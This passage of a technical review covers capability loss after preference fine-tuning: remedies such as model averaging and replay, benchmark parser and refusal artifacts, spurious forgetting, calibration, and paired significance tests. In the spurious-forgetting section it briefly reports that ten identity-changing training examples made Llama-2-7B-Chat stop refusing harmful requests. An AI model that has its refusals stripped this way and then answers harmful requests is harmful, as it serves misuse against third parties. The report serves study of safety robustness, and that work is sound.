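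The test of general ability was MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations in eight categories. GPT-4 scored the answers out of ten, and the table shows averages over three rounds of testing. PRO, another preference method, learns from a ranking of several answers.

| Method | Reasoning | Mathematics | Writing | All eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.07 | 2.85 | 7.23 | 5.58 |
| PRO | 4.35 | 1.87 | 6.55 | 5.27 |
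| PRO with DEFT | 3.25 | 3.23 | 6.91 | 5.54 |
| DPO | 3.70 | 2.67 | 7.23 | 5.55 |
| DPO with DEFT | 6.29 | 4.65 | 8.63 | 7.53 |

Ordinary DPO left the average almost unchanged and slightly lowered the scores for reasoning and mathematics. PRO lost about 0.3 points overall, but its reasoning score rose. Adding DEFT to PRO lowered the reasoning score. The rise under PRO alone conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that alignment harmed reasoning in particular.

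The last row is hard to interpret as reduced forgetting. DPO with DEFT scored almost 2 points above the SFT model and improved in every category, including mathematics, which the preference data did not target. Preventing a loss of 0.03 points cannot produce a gain of that size. The method may have taught the model something useful, or it may have changed the style of the model's answers in a way that GPT-4 scored higher. Tests with fixed correct answers would help distinguish these explanations.

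It is also unclear which part of the method mattered. Zhu and colleagues tested the data selection and the extra training term separately, but only on measures of preference learning and text similarity, not on MT-Bench. They compared their selection with two other filters but not with a random 5%. Because a random 5% was enough to prevent most of the loss in Kim and colleagues' Llama model, the benefit can't be credited to the selection method without that comparison.

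DEFT does have a clear practical advantage. It cut the training time from almost 49 hours to a little over three.

### A fair comparison of remedies

Every remedy can reduce forgetting if a developer applies it strongly enough, because a model that hardly changes will keep its old abilities. A comparison therefore needs two quantities:

gain kept = target gain with the remedy / target gain without it

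loss avoided = 1 − (loss elsewhere with the remedy / loss elsewhere without it)

In the following invented example, the average reward rises from 1.0 to 3.0 during ordinary training, while reading accuracy falls from 60% to 50%.

| Remedy | Reward | Reading | Gain kept | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop early | 2.6 | 53% | 80% | 30% |
| Average the parameters | 2.6 | 56% | 80% | 60% |
| Apply a strong penalty | 1.4 | 59% | 20% | 90% |

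Averaging is better than early stopping here because it keeps the same gain and avoids more of the loss. The penalty avoids the most loss but gives up most of the gain, so these figures don't show whether it or averaging is better. A weaker penalty might reach a reward of 2.6 with reading accuracy at 57%.

To compare remedies fairly, researchers test each one at several strengths and plot the target score against the other scores. Each remedy's best trade-offs form a curve called the Pareto front, along which one score can improve only if the other gets worse. One remedy is clearly better than another when its curve lies above the other's across the whole range.

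Lin and colleagues compared several methods on OpenLLaMA-3B: early stopping, penalties on changes to the parameters, a penalty on changes to the model's outputs, low-rank adaptation, and two forms of averaging. All of them reduced both the losses and the reward. Plain averaging of the parameters from before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off between the two than nearly all the other methods.

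### Early stopping, penalties and low-rank adaptation

Early stopping needs no extra training, only saved checkpoints. Lin and colleagues used checkpoints from rounds two, four, six and eight of their ten. Stopping early can avoid damage that appears late, such as the fall in common-sense accuracy. It does less for translation and reading, which declined steadily as the reward rose.

For PPO, Lin and colleagues also tried KL penalties with coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger penalties preserved more ability, but model averaging gave a considerably better trade-off. This is consistent with OpenAI's unsuccessful attempt to reverse InstructGPT's losses with a stronger penalty.

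The penalty also kept training stable in these experiments. Across more than 20 runs, Lin and colleagues saw PPO training break down before the model reached its best reward when the coefficient was below 0.05. The model would suddenly start refusing to answer or writing incomplete sentences. A developer choosing the coefficient therefore has to consider training stability as well as how much ability the penalty preserves.

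Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the form of the changes that training can make. It freezes a large parameter matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, ordinary training can change about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B and A together have 2 × 4,096 × 16, or about 131,000 numbers. A higher rank allows more complicated changes.

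In *CapTrack*, higher ranks and higher learning rates each improved performance on legal tasks and increased forgetting. Lin and colleagues found that the rank needed to get a reasonable reward depended on which layers they applied LoRA to. They needed a rank of 512 when they used only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A rank of 16 was enough when they also included the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

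LoRA may still be useful because it needs less memory, but these results give little reason to expect that it preserves other abilities without reducing performance on the target task.

### Replay

Replay, the remedy used in PPO-ptx, repaired much of InstructGPT's loss, but later experiments give a less consistent picture.

Lin and colleagues could test replay properly because OpenLLaMA's pretraining data are public. They had about 400 million tokens of alignment data and added up to four times as much pretraining text, which is about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion tokens used in pretraining. Replay did better than model averaging on reading comprehension and worse on common sense and translation. They suggest that the sample was too small to represent everything the model had learned. The paper gives even smaller shares than 0.13%, which don't match its own token counts, but the discrepancy doesn't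 affect this explanation.

CapTrack mixed general instructions or general preference pairs with the legal examples and compared the results with training on legal examples alone. This replay reduced some losses and increased others, especially in default behaviour and in carrying out instructions. General instruction data teach a style of assistance, such as a typical answer length, in a way that pretraining text does not. Adding them can therefore move an assistant away from its previous behaviour.

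They also replaced the whole legal mixture with equally large samples from Tulu 3's general training data. This did not consistently reduce forgetting. Instruction following got slightly worse, while adherence to a required format improved. The specialist data were therefore not the main cause of the losses, and a developer can't avoid those losses just by training on more general data.

Replay probably helps only if the added data cover the abilities at risk. A few translated passages may preserve translation ability better than a much larger collection of English conversations. None of these experiments tested this directly.

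### Averaging the parameters

If θ₀ holds the parameters before RLHF and θ holds those after it, plain averaging gives

θ_new = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

Averaging sets each parameter between its value in the starting checkpoint (α = 0) and its value in the fully trained model (α = 1). A parameter that rose from 0.50 to 0.70 during training would be 0.54 at α = 0.2. The developer can try many values of α without training again, so averaging takes little compute.

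Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 and report that it reduces the alignment tax without lowering alignment performance. By their formula, this setting places the new model only a fifth of the way from the SFT model to the RLHF model. It would be surprising if such a small step always kept the full alignment gain. Anyone who copies the setting should check which model their software gives the weight of 0.2, and measure the reward again.

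They then divided OpenLLaMA-3B's 26 layers into an input, a middle and an output part. Averaging only the input part improved both the reward and the scores on other tasks, and the same happened with models trained by PPO and DPO. Their explanation is that early layers represent basic features of language that chat and other tasks share, so combining two versions of those layers can help both.

Heterogeneous Model Averaging (HMA) therefore uses a separate α for each of the three parts of the network while holding their average fixed. It collects high-reward answers from the RLHF model and searches for the α values that make those answers most probable, so it needs no data from the tasks the developer wants to protect. HMA improved on plain averaging for rejection sampling, PPO and DPO. Dividing the network into six or nine parts raised the reward further but lowered reading performance, probably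 because the additional α values let the method fit the reward too closely.

Tuning a method to protect one ability can leave others unprotected. AdaMerging, an older method, adjusts the weights using data from a chosen task. When Lin and colleagues tuned it on reading comprehension, it did little to preserve common sense.

They also applied HMA to two finished 7-billion-parameter assistants. Zephyr-7B-β is a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO, and Zephyr-7B-Gemma is built on a Google model. The table shows how often each model's answers beat GPT-4's and its scores on other tasks.

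| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| With HMA | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| With HMA | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, but none by more than 1.5 points. The table does not include the SFT models, so it can't show how much DPO had lowered these scores or what share of the loss HMA recovered.

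### A trade-off with or without a free gain

CapTrack reports less favorable results for merging. It mainly used TIES, set to keep only a tenth of the parameter changes from instruction tuning before combining the models. Giving the trained model more weight improved legal performance but increased forgetting. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this trade-off remained with plain averaging, with several other merging methods, and in later merges of models trained with DPO.

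Much of this agrees with Lin and colleagues, who also found that plain averaging usually lowers the reward as it restores other abilities. They judged averaging favourably in comparison with other remedies. CapTrack examined whether merging removes the trade-off altogether, and did not plot all the remedies against one another in the same way. Averaging can therefore be the best available remedy without removing the trade-off.

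The studies disagree mainly on whether a developer can recover lost ability without a tradeoff. Lin and colleagues report such cases, with α = 0.2 and with averaging of the early layers. CapTrack found none, but it did not test separate weights for different parts of the network, and most of its merging experiments followed instruction tuning, which had caused much more forgetting than DPO.

The two studies also defined forgetting differently. Lin and colleagues counted losses in reading, translation and common sense. The CapTrack average includes answer length, formatting and willingness to answer. If legal training teaches a model to write shorter answers, moving its parameters back towards their starting values will lengthen them again. The CapTrack average counts this as less forgetting, although it may undo part of the intended effect of the training. A trade-off is harder to avoid when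 the measure of forgetting includes some of the intended changes.

Merging the instruction-tuned Llama model with the original and then applying DPO did somewhat better. This recovered part of the lost legal performance and kept some of the benefit of merging. The order could matter because merging first limits the damage from instruction tuning, while DPO can still adjust the merged model.

Because some of Harmon and colleagues' merges failed outright, a developer should also test each merged model from scratch.

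### Why the figures differ

The next table lists the main measurements with the conditions that produced them. Kim and colleagues' result is the average for their Llama model after DPO on all the harmlessness pairs.

| Measurement | Compared with | Training | Change on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 175B | Base model | SFT, then PPO | Translation −13 BLEU, SQuAD −18 F1 |
| GPT-4 | Base model | Post-training with RLHF | Exam questions +0.3 points |
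| Lin and colleagues, 3B | SFT model | Rejection sampling | Translation and reading down, common sense up and then down |
| Kim and colleagues, 8B | Finished assistant | DPO on harmlessness | −5.42 points over five tests |
| *CapTrack*, 4B to 80B | Finished assistants | DPO on mixed data | −2.43% on average, about −9% in other languages |
| Zhu and colleagues, 8B | SFT model | DPO on helpfulness and harmlessness | 5.58 to 5.55 out of 10 |

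Differences in the choice of tests explain much of the disagreement. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions changed little in GPT-4 and in the CapTrack models trained with DPO. Losses were larger in translation, in reading tests with free-form answers, and in tasks in languages other than English. One tentative explanation for this pattern is that preference data are mostly English conversations, which do little to preserve a model's ability in other languages. No study in the table varied only the language of the preference data.

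The loss seems to depend more on which examples a study selects from a data source than on the source itself. Lin, Kim and Zhu all used versions of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data but reported quite different results. Kim and colleagues' largest loss came from training only on harmlessness pairs. The CapTrack preference data were about 60% general conversation, reasoning and programming, so training on them exercised some of the abilities that the tests measured.

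Both studies trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, so the starting checkpoint can't explain why one found a loss of more than 5 points and the other found only minor forgetting on average across its models. The difference could come from the data mixture, the learning rate or the set of tests. Kim and colleagues' Qwen model lost much less than their Llama model after training on the same data, so the effect of a dataset also depends on the model.

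The starting checkpoint matters elsewhere, because a finished assistant has usually been through preference training already, while an SFT model has not. The assistant may have already lost the capabilities that are easiest to lose, in which case its later losses would be small even if the first round had caused large ones. The CapTrack figures therefore apply better to a company adapting somebody else's assistant than to a laboratory turning its own SFT model into one.

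Training length can determine whether a score rises or falls, as it did for common-sense scores in OpenLLaMA-3B. Two studies that use the same model, data and test can therefore disagree because one trained for longer. Comparing them at equal gains on the target would remove much of this difference, but the published gains are on different scales (reward, win rate, and accuracy on legal tasks).

Model size has the weakest support as a general explanation. Bai and colleagues found the worst losses in small models, many of them far smaller than the smallest CapTrack models, which have 4 billion parameters. Size may matter a great deal up to a few billion parameters and much less after that. Large models can still lose a lot on particular tasks, as InstructGPT did and as the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model did on multilingual tasks.

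## When does a score misreport what the model can do?

A benchmark score depends on the model's ability, but also on the prompt, the wording of the answer and the software that reads it. Preference fine-tuning often changes how a model words its answers, so its score can fall even when the ability is intact. Average accuracy can also stay the same when an ability gets worse.

### Answers that the software cannot read

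Most benchmarks rely on a parser, a short program that extracts the final answer from the model's text. When Harmon and colleagues read individual answers from models trained on code, they found that some models gave a number when the prompt asked for an option's letter. The Nemotron models often placed their answers inside Python code. Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B had apparently lost 17.7% of the questions, but the researchers warn that results for this group depend heavily on how the answers are extracted. Ignoring the requested format is a real fault, but it doesn't show that a model has lost knowledge of the subject.

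Refusals can also lower a score. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 chemistry questions correctly, and safety training then makes it refuse 60 questions about dangerous substances. If it used to get 50 of those right, its accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, even though it knows as much chemistry as before.

A test that limits the number of tokens can understate the ability of a model that gives long answers. If the model has learned to explain itself first, it may reach the limit before it gives its answer, leaving nothing for the parser to score.

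A chat template that suits only one of the two models can lower the other's score. The trained model may therefore look worse than it is when tested with the starting checkpoint's template. A template introduced during preference fine-tuning may instead give the starting checkpoint too low a score, which could hide a real loss.

### The AVeriTeC case

Aarnes and Setty (2026) show in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* how much unreadable answers can affect a score. They trained Qwen3-8B to check claims that contain numbers, such as a claim about the unemployment rate, against a passage of evidence. They used supervised training on labelled claims, not preference fine-tuning, but the same scoring problem applies to any before-and-after comparison.

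One test used 750 items from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims, including versions with altered numbers. The model had to return "true" or "false" in a fixed format. The base model gave no readable verdict on 281 items, while the fine-tuned model always gave one. The table shows accuracy in percent under three ways of treating the missing verdicts.

| Treatment | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Difference (points) |
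|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out each model's unreadable answers | 95.31 | 93.20 | −2.11 |
| Use only the 469 items that both models answered | 95.31 | 94.24 | −1.07 |
| Count unreadable answers as errors | 59.60 | 93.20 | +33.60 |

On the 469 shared items, the base model was right 447 times and the fine-tuned model 442 times, a gap that chance could easily produce. On the other 281, the base model got none right and the fine-tuned model got 257. The fine-tuned model's 33.6-point lead therefore comes from the 257 items it gained where the base model gave no readable verdict, minus the five it lost elsewhere. Aarnes and Setty describe the result as a gain in coverage, not in accuracy.

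Leaving out unreadable answers can also distort a score, because they may be concentrated among the hard questions. In a Spanish test, the base model gave no readable verdict on 42.5% of the claims that were false from the start, but on 75.6% of the originally true claims that were made false by changing a number. Its accuracy on the altered claims was 73.7% over the 175 of 717 items with readable verdicts, but 18.0% with missing verdicts counted as errors. The fine-tuned model scored 97.1%, so its lead was 23 points by the first measure and 79 by the second.

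Aarnes and Setty say that the true value lies between the two figures. That is plausible, but it assumes that the base model would have done no better on the missing items than on those it answered. The only certain limits are:

lowest possible accuracy = readable correct answers / all items

highest possible accuracy = (readable correct answers + unreadable answers) / all items

The base model's accuracy on AVeriTeC could be anywhere from 59.6% to 97.1%, depending on how many of its answers without a valid label are counted as right, so the test cannot show which model judges claims better overall. In Yuan's routing test, however, invalid labels cannot explain the whole drop in accuracy from 93.75% before DPO to 63.6% after it. Only 10.6% of the answers after DPO had no valid label, so accuracy would have been 74.2% even if all of them had been right.

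A better parser narrows the limits. In another experiment, Aarnes and Setty gave the base model examples of false numerical claims with explanations, and it began to explain its own verdicts. Their strict parser rejected 58.3% of the 6,175 replies. A looser parser that accepted the first valid verdict anywhere in the reply rejected only 1.9%, and overall accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.2%. But on true claims that remained true after rewording, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 71.5%, because the strict parser had been discarding many wrong answers. A looser parser can also make new mistakes, such as recording a verdict that the model considered and then rejected.

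### Skills that return

If a parser misses a correct answer, a reader can still find that answer in the model's output. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it but no longer apply it to that kind of question.

One way to check whether a low score reflects a lost ability is to change the prompt. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan did this with conjugate prompting, which rewrites a request so that it looks less like the fine-tuning data but needs the same ability, for example by translating it into another language. Harmon and colleagues summarize the study as finding that fine-tuning skews a model's inference about which task it faces rather than erasing its capabilities. If so, a model tuned on English chat might treat an English request for an older task as chat, but still perform that task when the request is in another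 language.

Another way is to retrain the model briefly. Retraining may teach the missing knowledge again, so Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed an experiment in which it could not. They invented 200,000 people, each with six facts such as a birthday and an employer. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of them, and then on questions and answers about the same people. Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 people who were not in the earlier training data.

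Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of training on the new people. The researchers then took checkpoints from the whole run, retrained each on half of the old questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half. A model can't infer one invented person's birthday from another's, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. The retrained checkpoints from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%. Even at the end of the run, when accuracy on the old questions was about 20%, retraining raised it to 96%.

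The ordinary scores required only the first token of the answer to be right, whereas the recovered scores required the whole answer to be right. The stricter standard can only lower the recovered scores, so the difference in scoring cannot explain the recovery. Zheng and colleagues call such cases spurious forgetting and attribute them to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a particular task.

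In the same study, training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that changed its stated identity made it stop refusing harmful requests. Its safety score on AdvBench, a set of such requests, fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals written by the original model brought the score back to about 99%. This recovery is weaker evidence that the original behaviour had survived, because a model that had newly learned to refuse everything would also score well on AdvBench.

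### Hidden facts and eroded facts

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how a model can fail to produce facts it still stores. They trained small models on invented biographies in which two groups of people had different sets of possible answers, then on new people whose answers all came from the second set. Recall of the first group's facts collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those facts, and then slowly declined.

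To see how the collapse works, suppose a model chooses the highest-scoring answer when asked for an old acquaintance's hometown.

| Possible answer | Before | After a common shift |
|---|---|---|
| Boston (correct, first set) | 5 | 5 |
| Denver (first set) | 3 | 3 |
| Oslo (second set) | 2 | 6 |

Early training on the new people makes every answer in the second set more likely, because that helps with all the new questions at once. The old question is worded similarly, so the same shift affects it and Oslo becomes the top answer. But Boston still ranks above Denver, which means the model has kept the information that distinguishes this person from others in the first group.

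Once the model has learned the new people individually, the common shift interferes with its answers about them, and training reverses it. The old facts can then reappear. Smaller changes to individual facts keep accumulating and cause the later, slow decline. Subtracting the common shift from a trained model's scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

Palit and colleagues found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Its recall of known facts recovered when the new training data described invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, but not when the data described real products and their manufacturers. They suggest that a product's type gives a clue to its maker, so the common shift remained useful and training never reversed it.

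The old facts were still largely present in both cases. Removing the largest component of each parameter change restored access to most of them, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. A drop in accuracy that lasts to the end of training can therefore mean that the model has lost access to facts it still stores.

These experiments used factual recall and ordinary supervised training, and OLMo 2 1B was the only pretrained model. They show that knowledge can be hidden, but not what share of the losses after RLHF or DPO this explains. Skills such as translation also differ from isolated facts, because brief retraining on some sentences can improve a model's translation of others.

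### The user's objection

A developer shouldn't dismiss a lower score just because a specialist can recover the skill. For most users, a skill they cannot access is lost. Someone who asks an assistant to translate a letter will not retrain the model or edit its parameters, and may not think to try another prompt.

The right measure depends on the question. A hidden ability still matters to a developer, who may be able to restore it with little effort, and to anyone worried about dangerous knowledge that safety training has only made harder to reach.

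| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| What will users get from an ordinary request? | Accuracy with the normal prompt and token limit, counting refusals and unusable answers as failures |
| What can the model do when somebody asks well? | Accuracy with the best prompt for each model, chosen on separate questions |
| Does the model still store the knowledge? | Recovery after brief retraining that does not teach the tested answers |

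*CapTrack* similarly measures what a model can do under good prompting separately from what it does by default. This distinction also applies to gains. Harmon and colleagues point out that a model often gains an item because it now follows a plain prompt, not because it has learned something new.

### Changes that cancel out

Average accuracy can also make a model look less changed than it is. The clearest measurements come from compression, which reduces the computing resources needed to run a model, for instance by storing its parameters with fewer bits. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six compression schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original model's, but up to 13.6% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These changes, which the researchers call flips, correspond to lost and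 gained items.

Nearly as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. This is surprising because a wrong answer on a four-option question can become right in only one way, but a right answer can change to any of three wrong options. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the top margin, the difference in probability between the model's first and second choices. A small disturbance is more likely to change an answer when this margin is small, and margins are smaller for wrong answers. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama2-70B's average margin was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit quantization scheme changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

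Suppose a model with those rates starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000. It loses 30 of them and changes 53 of its 400 wrong answers. If 40% of those changes are to the right option, it gains 21 right answers. Accuracy falls by only 0.9 points, although 51 answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Users may notice the difference. In MT-Bench conversations, compressed models with many flips gave clearly worse answers than the originals, even where benchmark accuracy was similar. Flips also had a 0.98 correlation with KL divergence on MMLU.

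Later studies of compressed models separate the amount of change from its direction. In *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), KL divergence consistently predicted the total number of items lost and gained, but predicted the balance between losses and gains only for some tasks and compression levels. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) links the number of changed decisions to how many questions have margins near zero.

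A large number of flips means something different after preference fine-tuning than after compression. A compressed model should copy the original, so every flip is a failure to do so. Preference fine-tuning is meant to change the model, and some gained items may be real improvements. Harmon and colleagues' Llama result, with about 11% lost and about 11% gained after instruction tuning, is a closer parallel to preference fine-tuning than the compression results are. A developer should correct for guesses and then examine the lost items by subject.

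### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model can keep every correct answer and still become less useful, because it is more certain of its wrong ones. A model is well calibrated if it is right on about 70% of the questions to which it gives 70% confidence. Researchers often measure departures from this by expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the questions into groups by confidence and calculate

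ECE = sum over groups of (share of questions in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

If a model gives 60% confidence to each of 100 answers and 60 are right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If training raises its confidence to 95% on every answer and the same 60 are right, accuracy stays the same but ECE rises to 0.35. Anyone who uses confidence to decide which answers to check by hand will then miss many more errors.

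*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) gives a reason to expect that preference fine-tuning will make a model's probabilities match its accuracy less well. In supervised training, a model does best by matching the frequencies in its data. If the answer to a question is "yes" in 70% of the examples, the model should learn a probability of about 70%. PPO and GRPO keep moving probability towards answers with even a slightly higher reward. DPO rewards a larger gap between the preferred and rejected answers, whether or not the resulting probabilities match how often the model is right.

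The researchers measured Qwen3-4B's confidence in its answers on seven benchmarks. For questions with fixed options, they divided the probability of the chosen answer by the total probability of all the options. For open-ended questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Supervised training reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable.

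Models with similar accuracy can differ in calibration. Before this training, Qwen3-4B and GLM4-9B averaged 78.2% and 77.3% accuracy on the benchmarks, but their calibration errors were 0.163 and 0.111.

The comparison of training methods has two limitations for studies of capability loss. Qwen3-4B had already been trained with GRPO, so supervised training was repairing an earlier effect. All three methods also trained on data from the same seven tasks and from the yes-or-no questions about the model's own answers, so the experiment measures calibration on familiar tasks. Confidence on OOD tasks might change differently.

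According to OpenAI's GPT-4 report, the model's exam accuracy was nearly the same before and after RLHF, but post-training reduced its calibration. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) proposes further fine-tuning to repair this kind of calibration loss.

### The same answer every time

Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's summaries more alike. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) examines how this affects uncertainty estimation. A common way to detect doubtful answers is to ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers disagree. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and grouped them by overlap in wording. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group, so there was no disagreement to help separate right answers from wrong ones.

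Liu also compared models from different stages of training. The table gives the share of questions on which all the answers fell into one group.

| Model or recipe | Before preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% (base model) | 28.5% |
| Zephyr, built on Mistral | 0.0% (base model), 1.5% (SFT) | 4.0% (DPO) |
| Tulu 3, built on Llama 3.1 | Not given | 0.5% |

Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse in variety, but the evidence better supports a strong effect in some finished models than a strong effect of DPO in general. In Zephyr, the rise after DPO is larger than the rise after SFT, but it is only 2.5 points. The change in Qwen is much larger, but it combines the effects of every stage between the base model and the finished assistant. Tulu 3 shows almost no collapse, even though its training includes DPO.

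The size of the effect also depends on how answers are grouped. Grouping them by a numerical measure of meaning instead of overlap in wording raised the headline figure from 40% to 79%. Grouping by wording may also make base models look more varied than they are, because their answers tend to ramble.

A model that knows the capital of France should give the same answer every time. Uniform answers become a problem when the model is wrong, or when a user can try several answers and keep the best. Suppose a model solves each of 100 programming problems on 30% of its attempts. With ten independent attempts per problem, it will solve about 97 of them. If training makes it always succeed on 40 problems and always fail on the other 60, its accuracy on a single attempt rises from 30% to 40%, but with ten attempts it now solves only 40 problems.

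### Measurements that separate the cases

When a score drops, a researcher can start by tallying the outcome of every answer from both models. The following numbers are an invented example with 1,000 arithmetic questions.

| Outcome | Starting checkpoint | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 720 | 600 |
| Wrong | 270 | 250 |
| Unreadable or cut off | 10 | 110 |
| Refused | 0 | 40 |

Accuracy fell by 12 points, but the number of readable wrong answers also fell. The researcher should therefore read the trained model's 110 unreadable answers, or a random sample of them, and rerun the truncated ones with a higher token limit. If 80 turn out to be correct, accuracy after training is 68%. Checking the starting checkpoint's 10 unreadable answers in the same way could raise its accuracy from 72% to as much as 73%, so the drop would be between 4 and 5 points.

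Changing the prompt can test for other reasons a score may be misleading. In Aarnes and Setty's main test, adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced unreadable answers from 17.9% to 2.4% on originally true claims made false by changing a number. Rewording or translating the question tests whether the problem is how the model interprets the request. The models before and after fine-tuning need to be tried with the same number of prompts, because the best of ten prompts will usually beat a single prompt even if no capability was lost.

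On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of the options show how strongly the model favored an answer. If the right option fell from 51% to 48% and another overtook it, the new error may reflect only a small change in the model, while a fall from 90% to 5% is a much larger one. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that answers that changed when the options were reordered were concentrated where the two leading options had similar probabilities. However, if a trained model tends to begin with a sentence instead of a letter, the probabilities of the letters may be a poor guide to its choice.

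Researchers can check for worse calibration by recording expected calibration error (ECE) for both models, and for less variety by drawing several answers per question from each. They need to do this even when accuracy has not fallen, since either problem can occur without affecting it.

Brief retraining takes the most resources of these tests and is the easiest to misread. The retraining examples must not contain the tested answers, but even then they may teach a general skill. Giving the same training to a comparable model that never had the skill is a useful control. If 100 examples bring the preference-tuned model back to its old translation score but barely help the control, the tuned model probably still had most of the ability. If both improve equally, the recovery may be new learning.

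## How much of a measured difference could be chance?

A benchmark is only a sample of the possible questions, so a model can score a few points lower after preference fine-tuning without being worse overall. Before looking for the cause of a drop, a researcher should work out how large a drop could occur by chance.

In an invented example, a test has 200 questions, and the starting checkpoint answers 160 of them correctly, or 80%. After preference fine-tuning, the model gets 12 of those 160 wrong but correctly answers 6 that the checkpoint missed. Its total falls to 154, or 77%, a drop of 3 percentage points.

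### The standard error of a score

Suppose the 200 questions are a random draw from a very large pool of similar questions, and the model would get a share p of the whole pool right. Each question then scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average score is p. The average squared score is also p, because squaring changes neither 0 nor 1, so the variance of a single score is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variances of independent questions add up to n × p(1 − p), and dividing the total score by n to get the accuracy divides the variance by n². The square root is the standard error:

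SE of an accuracy = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For the starting checkpoint, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores follows a bell curve, so about 95% of such tests would give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of p. The 95% confidence interval for the checkpoint therefore runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%.

If the two models had answered different sets of questions, their chance errors would be independent and the variances would add:

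SE of an unpaired difference = √( SE before² + SE after² )

In the example, this gives a standard error of √(2.83² + 2.98²), or 4.1 points, and a 95% interval of 8.0 points on either side of the measured change. The result would be compatible with anything from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 5.

The unpaired formula needs only the two accuracies and the number of questions, so a reader can apply it to almost any published table. For the 14.4-point gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT's PPO model on the 104 Winograd questions, the half-width is about 12 points. The gap is just large enough to be unlikely by chance, but the true loss could be from about 2 to 26 points.

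### The paired comparison

Both models in the example answered the same questions, which the unpaired formula does not take into account. A hard set of questions lowers both scores, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the chance variation in which questions were drawn. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends calculating the standard error from the differences between the two models' scores on each question.

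Each difference is −1 for a lost item, +1 for a gained item and 0 for an item that did not change. With b lost and c gained items, the average difference is

Δ = (c − b) / n

Every changed item has a squared difference of 1, so the average squared difference is (b + c)/n. Subtracting Δ² gives the variance of a single difference. Dividing this by n and taking the square root gives

SE of a paired difference = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

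With 12 lost and 6 gained items, the standard error is √(18 − 36/200) / 200, or 2.1 points. The half-width of the 95% interval falls from 8.0 to 4.1 points, and the interval runs from −7.1 to +1.1. It still includes zero, but an equally narrow interval without pairing would require almost four times as many questions.

At the same rates on 2,000 questions, 120 would be lost and 60 gained. The score would again drop by 3 points, but the interval would run from about −4.3 to −1.7, so chance would be a poor explanation. With ten times as many questions, the interval is about a third as wide, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions.

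McNemar's test checks whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain. It leaves out the 182 questions that did not change. If training had made the model neither better nor worse, each of the 18 changed questions would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The probability of at least 12 losses among the 18 would then be 0.119. Doubling this, to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction, gives an exact p-value of 0.24.

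A p-value of 0.24 means that a model with no overall change would produce a split at least this uneven in about a quarter of such tests. It is not the probability that the model lost nothing, and the interval still includes a loss of 7 points. Showing that any loss is small requires an equivalence test.

### Small test sets

The intervals so far rely on the bell curve, which can be a poor approximation when a test has few questions. In the ICML paper *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using it with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which researchers obtain by redrawing the questions at random many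 times and recalculating the score, also fell short of 95%.

The failure is most obvious at the extremes. If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as though 20 questions had settled the matter. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for a single score. One is the Wilson interval:

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

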